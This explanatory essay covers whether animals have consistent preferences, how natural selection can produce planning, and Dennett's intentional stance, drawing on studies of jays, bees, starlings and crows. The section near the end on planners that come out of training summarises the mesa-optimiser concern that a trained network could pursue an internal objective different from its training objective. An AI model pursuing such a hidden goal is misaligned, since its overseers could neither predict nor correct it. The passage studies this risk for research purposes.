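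|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 2 at 42 cm | 71% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm, or 3 at 56 cm | 82% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 3 at 56 cm | 48% |

If each option had a fixed value, the gap in value between the first and the third would be the sum of the other two gaps. The jays should then have preferred one raisin to three at least as strongly as they preferred two to three. Instead, they had no clear preference between one raisin and three, which violated transitivity, although their preferences did not form a complete circle. Perhaps a jay ignored the danger only when the extra food was large enough to notice, and one extra raisin was too little.

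Some honeybees have made choices that don't fit a consistent ranking. For *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir gave 15 bees choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. They may have compared the flowers on depth and volume separately instead of giving each flower an overall value. Fixed values could explain the choices of the other 12.

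A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of a group of worms rank three odours 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds of the worms then prefer odour 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports such a cycle among three odours in a roundworm, and rules out a mix of consistent worms with different rankings as the explanation.

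The researchers found that circle by adjusting the doses of the odours until it appeared reliably, and Waite also chose options that were likely to produce inconsistent choices. Such experiments show that circles can occur, but not that they are common. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that analyses of many sets of human and animal data found relatively few violations of transitivity. For example, *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies ranked females from a diverse set of inbred lines in a single transitive order, and that their choices brought them more offspring.

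### Hunger and the other options

Violations of independence may be easier to produce. Bateson et al. (2002) define one version of the principle, regularity, as the requirement that adding an option never makes an animal choose one of the original options more often. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith) reports that an added option changed both species' relative preference between the original two. Even slime moulds, which have no nervous system, can change their choice between two foods when a third is present. Huneman and Martens (2017) list amoebas, starlings, hummingbirds and honeybees as violating economic rationality.

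These results may simply reflect changes in how hungry the animals were. People can read a description of their options, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which can leave it hungrier or fuller. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later is not being inconsistent.

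In one experiment, starlings chose between a larger, later meal and a smaller, earlier one. During training, the birds were also offered one of two inferior options, called decoys. One decoy provided more food over time than the other, so birds trained with it were better fed.

| What differed between the two treatments | Did the preference between the two main options change? |
|---|---|
| Amount of extra food, with no decoys | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
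| Decoy, and therefore food intake | Probably (*p* = 0.06) |
| Decoy, with food intake made equal | No sign of it (*p* = 0.68) |

With only six birds in each decoy group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. But the first row shows that a change in food intake alone shifted the preference.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could also explain an experiment in which grey jays took more risks for three raisins if they had previously chosen only between single raisins. Those jays had collected about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 for the others, so they may have needed the food more. But in 2007 Waite and his colleagues enlarged some jays' hoards, and the birds tended to become more willing to face danger for food, which counts against this explanation.

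Hunger doesn't easily explain Waite's original result either. The average choices imply that a jay collected about 109 raisins when choosing between two and three, and about 102 when choosing between one and three. Its hoard grew at nearly the same rate in both tests, but it chose the safer option 82 per cent of the time in the first and 48 per cent in the second.

Animals' food choices can depend on past hunger as well as present hunger. Starlings and locusts value a food partly by how hungry they were when they learned about it, so they may prefer whichever of two equally good foods they learned about when they were hungrier.

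### Inconsistent choices that pay

An animal's best choice can also depend on what it is likely to find later. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed this for foods that take different amounts of time to eat, as the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains. In an invented example, a bird searches for two minutes before each meal and always finds two foods, A and B, but can eat only one. A gives 20 units of energy and takes two minutes to eat, while B gives 36 units and takes four minutes.

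- If it always takes A, it gains 20 ÷ 4 = 5 units a minute.
- If it always takes B, it gains 36 ÷ 6 = 6 units a minute, so B is better.

Now suppose that half of its searches also turn up C, which gives 45 units and takes one minute. The bird should always take C when it can. Over two typical searches, one with C and one without:

- If it takes A when there is no C, it gains (45 + 20) ÷ (3 + 4) ≈ 9.3 units a minute.
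- If it takes B, it gains (45 + 36) ÷ (3 + 6) = 9 units a minute.
- If it takes neither and searches again, it gains 45 ÷ (3 + 2) = 9 units a minute.

The bird might now find C in the time it would spend eating B, so A is better. Adding C has raised A's share of the bird's meals from none to half, which violates regularity, yet the bird is maximising its energy intake.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that the best strategy can violate transitivity too, because the options an animal rejects now may still be available later. If a reliable food will still be there tomorrow, a bird can fall back on it after a run of bad luck, so it can risk trying for something richer but less certain today. The same risk may be too dangerous if a different food takes the reliable one's place, so the value of an option depends on what it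 is paired with.

This shows that a violation need not be a mistake, but not that any particular violation was adaptive. Waite used a similar model to reproduce the pattern in his jays' choices, but did not claim that the pattern benefited the birds.

Disputes about whether such animals are rational often mix up different questions. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) uses three senses of "rational" that the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished in 2006. Philosophers and psychologists ask whether a belief or decision came from appropriate reasoning, economists ask whether choices are consistent, and biologists ask whether behaviour maximises fitness. The bird that switches from B to A is rational in the biological sense but not the economic one. A jewel beetle that always preferred beer bottles to females would be rational in the economic sense but not the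 biological one, because it would leave no offspring. A couple who use contraception after careful thought may be rational in the philosophical and economic senses but not the biological one.

Gigerenzer, in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, reports an example from Kacelnik and his colleagues in which animals sometimes try a poorer source of food to check whether it has improved. Their choices can look intransitive, but the information may be worth the food they give up.

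### What preferences are for

So far, "preference" has meant a pattern in what an animal chooses. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses the word for an internal state that represents the expected value of an outcome or action. He argues that such states evolved because they help animals use their bodies efficiently. An animal can't drink at the river and feed on the hill at the same time, and the options differ in the energy and time they take and the danger they involve. If the nervous system puts all of these on one scale, the animal can accept a little more danger to get a lot of water.

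Some brains do seem to contain such a scale. Spurrett cites experiments in which monkeys looked at one of two targets to earn juice. Before a monkey moved its eyes, activity in the cells associated with each movement varied with the reward the monkey could expect from that movement.

Mechanisms simpler than preferences can often produce suitable behaviour. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, including their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, so they don't need to represent their eggs as bad food. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that a fixed order of priorities, in which one need overrides another, is enough for most animals. Spurrett replies that an animal with such an order can't give up a little of one good for a lot of another. He expects preferences to evolve only where the same body parts have several uses, the right choice is hard to tell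 from simple cues, and the benefits of representing values outweigh the disadvantages.

For the same reason, he thinks no organism represents expected utility completely and consistently. Nerve cells have a limited range of firing rates, so they encode values relative to what else is on offer. Adding a poor option can then shrink the represented difference between two good ones, which would produce violations of independence. Brains also simplify by grouping options. An animal may choose between feeding and resting before it considers any particular food, and it may flee as soon as danger passes a threshold, without comparing flight with other options. Many parts of the brain also evaluate options in parallel, and their evaluations can conflict. A jay could therefore rank foods quite finely but have no ranking that covers food, sleep and escape.

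### A test that nothing can fail

So far the criterion has seemed too strict, but it can also be too lax. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function if utilities can depend on whole histories, including the actions in them. Take any system, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Then define

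*U(h, a)* = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the function can assign 1 to whatever the system does at each step and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises utility perfectly, though it doesn't seem to want anything. A goose that keeps pulling at an egg that is no longer there also maximises utility perfectly.

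The same trick removes the inconsistency in the choices of Waite's jays. If an outcome includes the option the bird turned down, then "one raisin instead of two" and "one raisin instead of three" are different outcomes, and the jays never faced the same option twice. The defence based on an animal's state and future opportunities also describes outcomes more finely, so it needs some limit, or any choices would count as consistent.

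One possible limit is to let utilities depend only on the state of the world at a given time. The jay in the money pump ends each round with the same peanut and fewer seeds, and under this restriction its choices can't be explained by saying that it values the swapping itself. Shah agrees that the restriction makes the theory more informative, but objects that such utilities can't capture everything we care about, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system's utilities would take this form. For animals, a more practical rule is to list the relevant features of an outcome before the experiment, and to add another only with separate evidence that it matters. Schuck-Paim and colleagues met this standard for food intake when they showed that extra food shifted the starlings' preference without any decoy.

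If researchers specify the outcomes in advance, an animal can fail a test of consistency, but the test is weak when there are few options. Three foods make three pairs and 2³ = 8 possible patterns of preference, six of which are transitive, so an animal whose preference in each pair was random would pass three times in four. Ten foods make 45 pairs, and only about one in ten million of the possible patterns is transitive.

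Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not just on how it behaves. Shah himself expects a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because a function has to be fairly simple to be represented explicitly. Considering what is inside the system rules out the twitching robot, but it also means that choices alone are not enough to identify an agent.

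Even with both limits, consistent choices don't show whether an animal predicts the results of its actions. A rat that always takes the action with the highest stored value has perfectly transitive preferences among its actions, but it will still press a lever for food that now makes it sick.

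## How blind selection can build an animal that plans

Some animals probably do act on foresight. The crows that solved Gruber's mixed problems seem to have fetched one tool to get another. Natural selection built their brains without any foresight of its own. A variant that makes a brain slightly better at prediction can spread for the same reason as one that makes legs slightly longer, because earlier carriers left more offspring.

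Arbital describes natural selection as optimising for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced explicit consequentialists, meaning humans. That is a fair account of the history, but it doesn't show that strong selection always leads to planning. Bacteria have been evolving for far longer than animals have existed, and *E. coli* still swims by run and tumble. Planning should spread only where it brings more offspring than simpler kinds of control, and only if selection can reach it through stages that aren't too harmful.

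Selection also has to build on what already exists. *Thou Art Godshatter* contrasts selection with a programmer, who can rework a whole design at once. Any animal that evolved to plan therefore inherited the rewards that already guided its ancestors, such as the taste of fat.

### What planning saves and what it costs

Selection is slow because each life provides so little information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business in which the only feedback is whether you go bankrupt. You make millions of decisions, and the outcome doesn't show which ones were mistakes. An animal that learns from rewards gets feedback many times in its life, and one with a model of its environment can make better use of that feedback.

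Learning a model of its surroundings and planning with it can greatly reduce the number of attempts an artificial learner needs. The same essay describes PILCO, a program that can master a simple balancing task this way in as few as 10 attempts. Standard methods that strengthen whatever preceded success can struggle to master it in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle problems much harder than this one.

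An animal faces the same difficulty. Mugan and MacIver (2020) note in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* that planning time grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while the time needed for a habit stays constant. An animal that can move in four directions has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves and about 268 million of fourteen.

Brains also use a lot of energy. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) reports that birds and mammals have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size and use about 20 times as much energy. Reptiles with relatively large brains tend to live shorter lives, while birds and mammals with relatively large brains tend to live longer. Osvath and Johansson favour the hypothesis that the extra neurons make up for the energy they use by helping the animal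 find food. A warm-blooded animal can remember where food was, in what weather and at what time of day, and simulate several trips before it sets out. The comparison doesn't isolate planning, though, since birds and mammals also use their brains for other things, such as raising young.

Finally, a model can be wrong. If each step of a forecast has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all ten steps of a ten-step forecast will be right only about 35 per cent of the time. An animal can reduce these errors by planning again after every step, but that takes even more computation. A habit avoids this problem because it depends on the results of the animal's past actions, but it fails when conditions change.

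### Dennett's tower and its branches

Dennett arranged the ways of arriving at good behaviour in a Tower of Generate and Test, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. On every floor, one process produces variants and another removes the bad ones. Suppose a poisonous berry starts to grow in a forest.

- Darwinian creatures have only inherited responses. Those that like the berry die, and after many generations most of the population avoids it.
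- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn from reward and punishment. One that eats a little and falls ill will eat less next time.
- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in imagination. One of them might foresee the illness and leave the berry alone. Popper said that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead".
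- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, think with tools they get from their culture, especially language. One of them can heed a warning from someone who has already been ill.

Mistakes do less harm towards the top of the tower. Only Popperian and Gregorian creatures can avoid the berry without anyone in their own generation tasting it, and a Gregorian creature can do so without working anything out.

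Godfrey-Smith accepts the lower floors but adds one between the first two, for what he calls a Humean creature. Through classical conditioning, this creature learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. It need not try anything out or notice whether its response did any good. He draws on a 2013 review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng of the kinds of learning found in different animals. Classical conditioning appears in almost every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including in a roundworm with 302 neurons, and apparently even in a sea anemone. Learning by reward appears in fewer groups. Bees, crabs and crickets can do it, but the reviewers found no reports of it in spiders, wasps or millipedes.

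If the list is roughly right, every animal that learns by reward can also learn what predicts what, but some animals can do only the second. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is because simple classical conditioning needs only a few neurons that strengthen their connections when they fire together, whereas learning by reward also needs some way for the results of an action to change later behaviour. He concludes that the first way of adapting within a lifetime that selection built was not another process of trial and error. This complicates Dennett's scheme, in which every floor is a new version of generate and test.

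Above the Skinnerian floor, Godfrey-Smith replaces the tower with branches. An animal that learns by reward might go on to acquire any of several abilities, in no fixed order:

- using abstract relations such as "larger than"
- reasoning about causes well enough to intervene
- imitating others
- mapping its surroundings.

Different animals seem to have different combinations of these abilities. Bees can use abstract relations, find their way as if by a map and copy one another, but may not really understand causes. Tortoises and stingrays can imitate, although neither is very social. Godfrey-Smith thinks testing actions in imagination builds on one or more of these abilities, so there may be several routes to it.

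Experiments with New Caledonian crows suggest that the branches are separate. If the wind shakes a tree and fruit falls, an animal that understands the cause could shake the tree itself the next time. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave crows a similar opportunity with a puzzle box. Two-year-old children used it, but the crows did not. The crows succeeded only by repeating actions that had already brought food. Yet Gruber's New Caledonian crows could probably choose one tool in order to get another. The evidence for the branches is still patchy, because an ability may be unreported only because nobody has designed the right test.

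Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett sometimes made it too easy to count as Popperian. Dennett included any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter what it tries, including fish. Classical conditioning would meet that standard. Godfrey-Smith requires the animal to assess the consequences of an action internally before performing it. People can do this, and he considers it possible but unproven in some mammals and birds. His stricter standard is close to Yudkowsky's definition of a consequentialist and is better for asking whether animals have foresight.

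Imitation can also evolve before planning. In a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, animals that copy others can spread among animals that learn by trial and error, because copiers avoid the effort and risk of learning that way. Once copiers are common, however, they often copy one another's outdated behaviour, and learners become more common again. When the two groups reach a balance, average fitness is the same as it was when every animal learned alone.

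### When learning guides evolution

A planner needs a model of its surroundings and a way to judge the model's predictions. If neither were useful without the other, selection would have no gradual route to planning. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) studied an extreme version of this general problem and showed how learning might help solve it.

"How Learning Can Guide Evolution" (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated a population of organisms with 20 genes each. Every gene controlled one possible connection in a neural network, and only one arrangement of the 20 connections was useful. An organism with 19 connections right did no better than one with none. Each gene had a right version, a wrong version, and an "open" version that let the organism set the connection by guessing.

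Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. There were 1,000 organisms, and at the start each gene had a 25 per cent chance of being right, a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and a 50 per cent chance of being open. An organism could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and it stopped if it hit on the useful arrangement. If it did so after *i* guesses, its fitness was

*F* = 1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*) ÷ 1000

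An organism born with every gene right had a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms were more likely to become parents. They passed on the genes they were born with, but not what they had learned.

A single wrong gene made success impossible. In the first generation, only about 3 organisms in 1,000 had no wrong genes, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. Such an organism would typically have about 13 open connections, so each guess had 1 chance in 2¹³ = 8,192 of being right, and it had about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding in its lifetime. That was enough to give selection a start. The formula gives the following averages for organisms with no wrong genes:

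| Open connections | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, every organism would have a fitness of 1 except those with all 20 genes right, so selection could not favour organisms with only some of them right. Learning lets fitness rise gradually. Each open gene that changes to the right version halves the number of combinations left to guess, so the organism tends to succeed sooner.

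*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong genes disappeared by about the twentieth generation, leaving roughly 55 per cent right and 45 per cent open. Turney puts the average fitness after 50 generations at about 11.6, compared with about 1 for a population that can't learn. Many genes stayed open because a few guesses usually settle the last five, so the table shows a gain in fitness of only 0.6 from replacing them with right ones. When Inman Harvey ran the simulation for 500 generations, the open genes became rarer but never vanished, which Turney attributes to mutation.

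Learning took time, so organisms that had less to learn left more offspring, and later generations largely knew from birth what early ones had to learn. This looks like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, but no information passed from an organism's guesses to its genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed something like this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect. It is one way instinct can replace learning. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about the squirrel thought this must happen often, but knew of no mechanism.

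Evolution without learning can sometimes solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem, although they reported that it never did. They argued that mating would break up the genes of any perfect organism that arose, leaving it with fewer than one perfect offspring on average. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that the average is slightly more than one. Under the simulation's rules, a perfect organism mating with a random partner has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing a perfect offspring, and it mates about 20 times because it has 20 times the basic fitness. In the paper's 100 runs without learning, the perfect genotype took over within 150 generations in 14.

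Learning therefore isn't essential, but 86 runs still failed, so it seems to help a great deal in a population of 1,000. Learning matters much less in very large populations that reproduce without sex, where Santos and colleagues calculate that selection alone would need only about 15 generations. They also find no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. Hinton and Nowlan thought the effect would be of little interest if half-built adaptations are usually useful.

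Cooperation can also give an incomplete adaptation some value. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting simulated organisms into groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly to about 16 and then slowly towards 20.

Neither simulation contains any planning. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms guess blindly and must already be able to recognise success. From this, Hinton and Nowlan infer in a footnote that some traits animals now inherit may once have been goals of their ancestors' behaviour. Selection may have had a smaller gap to cross to produce planning than it did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Osvath and Johansson describe fish that find their way with mental maps and take shortcuts, and Mugan and MacIver suggest that such maps have uses besides planning.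 If so, selection could have built the maps for those uses first.

### When fleeing prey should plan

Mugan and MacIver wanted to know where planning would be worth the effort. They simulated a prey animal trying to cross a 15-by-15 grid to safety while hunted by a predator, which chased it three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved more or less at random. On average, the predator was one and a half times as fast as the prey.

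Some of the prey planned. Before each move, they simulated possible moves from their current position and the predator's replies, estimated where these would lead, and used those estimates to choose a move. Mugan and MacIver let them simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states per move.

The other prey acted from habit. Each had a set of paths that had previously led to safety. It picked one, favouring those that had worked well, and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went.

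In the first experiment, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. The planners survived more often when they could see further. But habit and planning with 5,000 states did not differ significantly at any visual range. Most successful paths ran along the edges, and a prey animal that knew those paths had little to gain from working them out again.

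In the second experiment, Mugan and MacIver added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. The prey could now see any distance unless something was in the way. They measured clutter by its entropy,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the proportion of squares with an obstacle. Entropy is 0 for an empty grid and rises as *p* approaches a half. They made 20 grids at each of ten levels.

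| Entropy | Squares with obstacles, roughly | Survival by planning and by habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 to 5% | No significant difference |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 to 15% | Planning clearly better (*p* < 0.0001) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 19 to 32% | No significant difference |

The prey again kept to similar paths when there were few obstacles, and had few ways through when there were many. With a moderate number, open patches lay beside closed ones and the best route depended on what the predator did. The planners used the obstacles to hide, sometimes moving back and forth behind one until it was safe to go on, which prey following a fixed path couldn't do.

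Planning also required good information to be useful. In Mugan and MacIver's grids with the most varied escape routes, planners that could see only one to five squares did no better than long-sighted prey that relied on habit. These planners often lost sight of the predator and had to plan for all the places it might be.

Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that relied on habit in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing a well-connected one. In the more complex grids, these prey survived about as often as prey that planned constantly. Rats might limit their planning in a similar way, since their place-cell activity sometimes sweeps ahead of them at junctions.

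Mugan and MacIver link their results to vertebrates' move onto land about 380 million years ago. Animals can see roughly a hundred times as far in air as in water, and a patchy landscape such as savanna resembles the grids in which planning did best. Portia and other jumping spiders fit this idea in one respect, because they have unusually sharp eyes for invertebrates. Reptiles fit it less well. Many live on land and see well, but Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that there is less evidence that they plan than that they have mental maps. Osvath and Johansson think that elaborate mental travel became worthwhile only when warm-blooded animals could cover long distances and had to find much more food. Seeing farther on land may therefore have made planning useful without being enough to produce it.

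Nothing in the simulation reproduces or evolves, so it shows where planning would help, but not that selection would produce it. The planners also know the whole map and have an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves, which no real animal has when it first meets a predator. Planning uses no energy, and the predator doesn't move while they plan. Even so, with 5,000 states they can look only six moves ahead, while safety is at least fourteen moves away.

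The habits are also unusually rigid. Mugan and MacIver copied them from the planners' successful paths so that both kinds of prey would start with equally good knowledge. This makes the comparison clean, but prey following a habit ignore the predator completely once they have started a path. A real animal could follow a rule such as "keep a bush between you and the predator", which responds to the predator's movements without predicting them. Stored values that depended on both animals' positions could also guide the prey flexibly without a model. The experiment shows that planning beats replaying a route in a patchy landscape, but not that it beats the best rule that doesn't use prediction.

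### Planners that come out of training

AI researchers have a similar question about the systems they train. Training usually adjusts a neural network's parameters, step by step, in whatever direction improves its score. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues asked when such a process would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well by an objective it represents internally. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and their main example was humans, as products of evolution.

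Hubinger and his colleagues expected varied tasks to favour networks that search for solutions, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. They expected limits on computing time to work against such networks. Mugan and MacIver's results fit the first expectation, since planning did best where successful paths varied most. Hubinger and his colleagues were mainly worried that the network's objective might differ from the one used in training, much as people, who were selected for leaving descendants, came to want sex and sweet food instead.

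In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found good evidence that a neural network had learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Yet Bush and colleagues could read from its internal activity which way it would later push each box. When they altered that activity, the network's moves changed to match. It seemed to build its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to improve them if it had extra time before moving.

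A learning process that only strengthens what worked can produce a system that looks ahead, so a long history of reward doesn't prove that an animal chooses by stored values. However, this result comes from one game and one type of network. That network repeats its computations several times before each move, which makes planning easier to learn.

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can extract an approximate model of the surroundings from the choices of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. For example, suppose that pressing a lever releases a pellet with some fixed probability. We let the agent choose between two goals, getting at most 30 pellets from 100 presses or getting more than 30, and then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 30. A competent agent will switch from one goal to the other near the number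 of pellets it should expect, and dividing that number by the number of presses gives an estimate of the probability. The estimate becomes more accurate with more presses.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that its surroundings follow fixed rules. It doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. We can infer little from it about a wasp that provisions nests or a bacterium that climbs gradients, since each can succeed at a few tasks with rules that suit those tasks. It also doesn't show that a versatile agent runs its model forward before acting, only that the agent's behaviour contains the model's information.

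Critics of the comparison between evolution and neural network training, such as the AI researcher Quintin Pope, stress that selection shaped people's adult desires only indirectly. It shaped genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and rewards, and each brain learned from its own experience. What people learned died with them, apart from what they passed on through culture. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce a network's behaviour, and the network keeps the changes. Engineers can also choose the network's experiences and correct it repeatedly, whereas selection can't correct an individual's desires during its lifetime.

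This is a serious objection to using human history to predict how far a trained network's goals will depart from its training. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that a process without foresight can produce a system with foresight, and the Sokoban network supports that claim directly. Some AI training also resembles evolution more closely. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a population of 30 programs that learned to play capture the flag. Each learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag, while a slower process replaced programs that did poorly with altered copies of better ones. A program could have learned to collect points at its team's expense, but programs that lost matches tended to be replaced, along with the internal rewards that had led them to play badly.

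## Agency judged by prediction and intervention

Researchers can find out whether a neural network plans by reading and altering its internal activity. They can seldom do this as fully with an animal, but Dennett argued that crediting an animal with a mind doesn't require such access. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them.

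### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about a system's materials to predict, for example, where a thrown stone will land. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed. We can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring then without knowing what is inside it, though we will be wrong if it is broken. From the intentional stance, we work out what a system ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. A chess player can predict that a computer will take an undefended queen without reading its program.

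Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter of what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. Interpretationists think it is more like whether someone has style or talent. Dennett took a position between the two, holding that facts about belief are objective but that we can see them only by taking the intentional stance.

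He illustrated this with a Martian who knows all of physics and competes with an ordinary person at prediction. They watch a woman take a phone call from her husband, who says he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can calculate this from the movements of countless particles, but can't understand how the person did it. The prediction would come true whichever of several roads the husband took and whichever shop he stopped at, and the Martian's calculation leaves out what these possible journeys have in common.

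We can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is a lectern, which could be described as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that. The intentional stance is useful only if it lets us predict behaviour that we could not predict as easily without it.

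### Patterns in the noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks in what sense a pattern of beliefs and desires is real, and compares it to a visual pattern that remains recognisable despite errors. Each of his pictures has 900 positions, filled by alternating blocks of ten dots and ten blanks. A computer adds noise by changing some proportion of the positions.

We could send someone a picture by listing all 900 positions, one bit for each. We could also describe the blocks in a sentence and then list the exceptions. Information theory gives the approximate number of bits that the list of exceptions needs:

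| Positions changed | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it. By this standard, a pattern of blocks is still real when a quarter of the positions are wrong, whether or not anyone notices it, but not when half are wrong.

Different descriptions can pass this test for the same data. One observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions, and another a complicated pattern with few. For example, one biologist might predict a cat's hunting from hunger alone, while another adds a separate desire to kill. Both will do better than chance, and they will sometimes disagree about what the cat will do next. Experiments can often decide between them, as Adamec's did when hungry cats left their food to attack a rat. Dennett thought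 that two such accounts could still do equally well overall after all the experiments, and that there would then be no further fact about which desires the cat really had.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to translate a system's physical states into the pattern we claim to find in it. The system has the pattern if a short program can do the translation faithfully, but if the program has to be very long, the pattern probably comes from the program rather than the system.

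### Agents against devices

The first formal version of the stance considered here turns it into a contest between two kinds of explanation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a device if we describe it directly by how it responds to each input, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They give the two kinds equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes's rule:

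*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) ÷ (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

*M*(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses, averaged over all the goals considered. *M*(device) is the equivalent for the device hypotheses.

Suppose an animal at a junction turns towards food in all ten trials. If it is an agent that wants food and chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, the probability of this record is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If it is a device that turns at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. The record is therefore about 357 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the random one.

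A random turner is a very weak alternative, however. A device that turns towards the stronger smell 90 per cent of the time gives the record the same probability as the agent hypothesis does, so the odds between them are even. If we split the device side's weight equally between the two devices, the odds favour the agent by 2 to 1, but only because half of that weight went to the random turner, which predicts the record poorly. If we then split the agent side's weight equally among four goals, three of which predict the turns no better than chance, the odds favour the devices by 2 to 1 on the same record.

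We could separate the hypotheses better by letting the animal see the food while a fan carries its smell to the other side. If the animal turned towards the food in each of ten more trials, the odds would favour the agent over the scent-follower by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. But someone could then propose a device that turns towards the sight of food, and the odds between that device and the agent would be even.

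Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle wanted to reach a particular balloon. Under the device hypotheses, it responded only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it.

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.
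- When it went straight to a balloon, they were over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, an agent was still the better explanation, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.
- When it headed for one balloon and then turned to another, it looked like an agent only if the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal.

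Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the method has been tried only in small grids like this one.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss a thermostat, which is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The go-playing program AlphaGo contained a network that could play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. They therefore say that the network strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the board. Their definition of an agent covers pseudo-consequentialists as well as systems that forecast.

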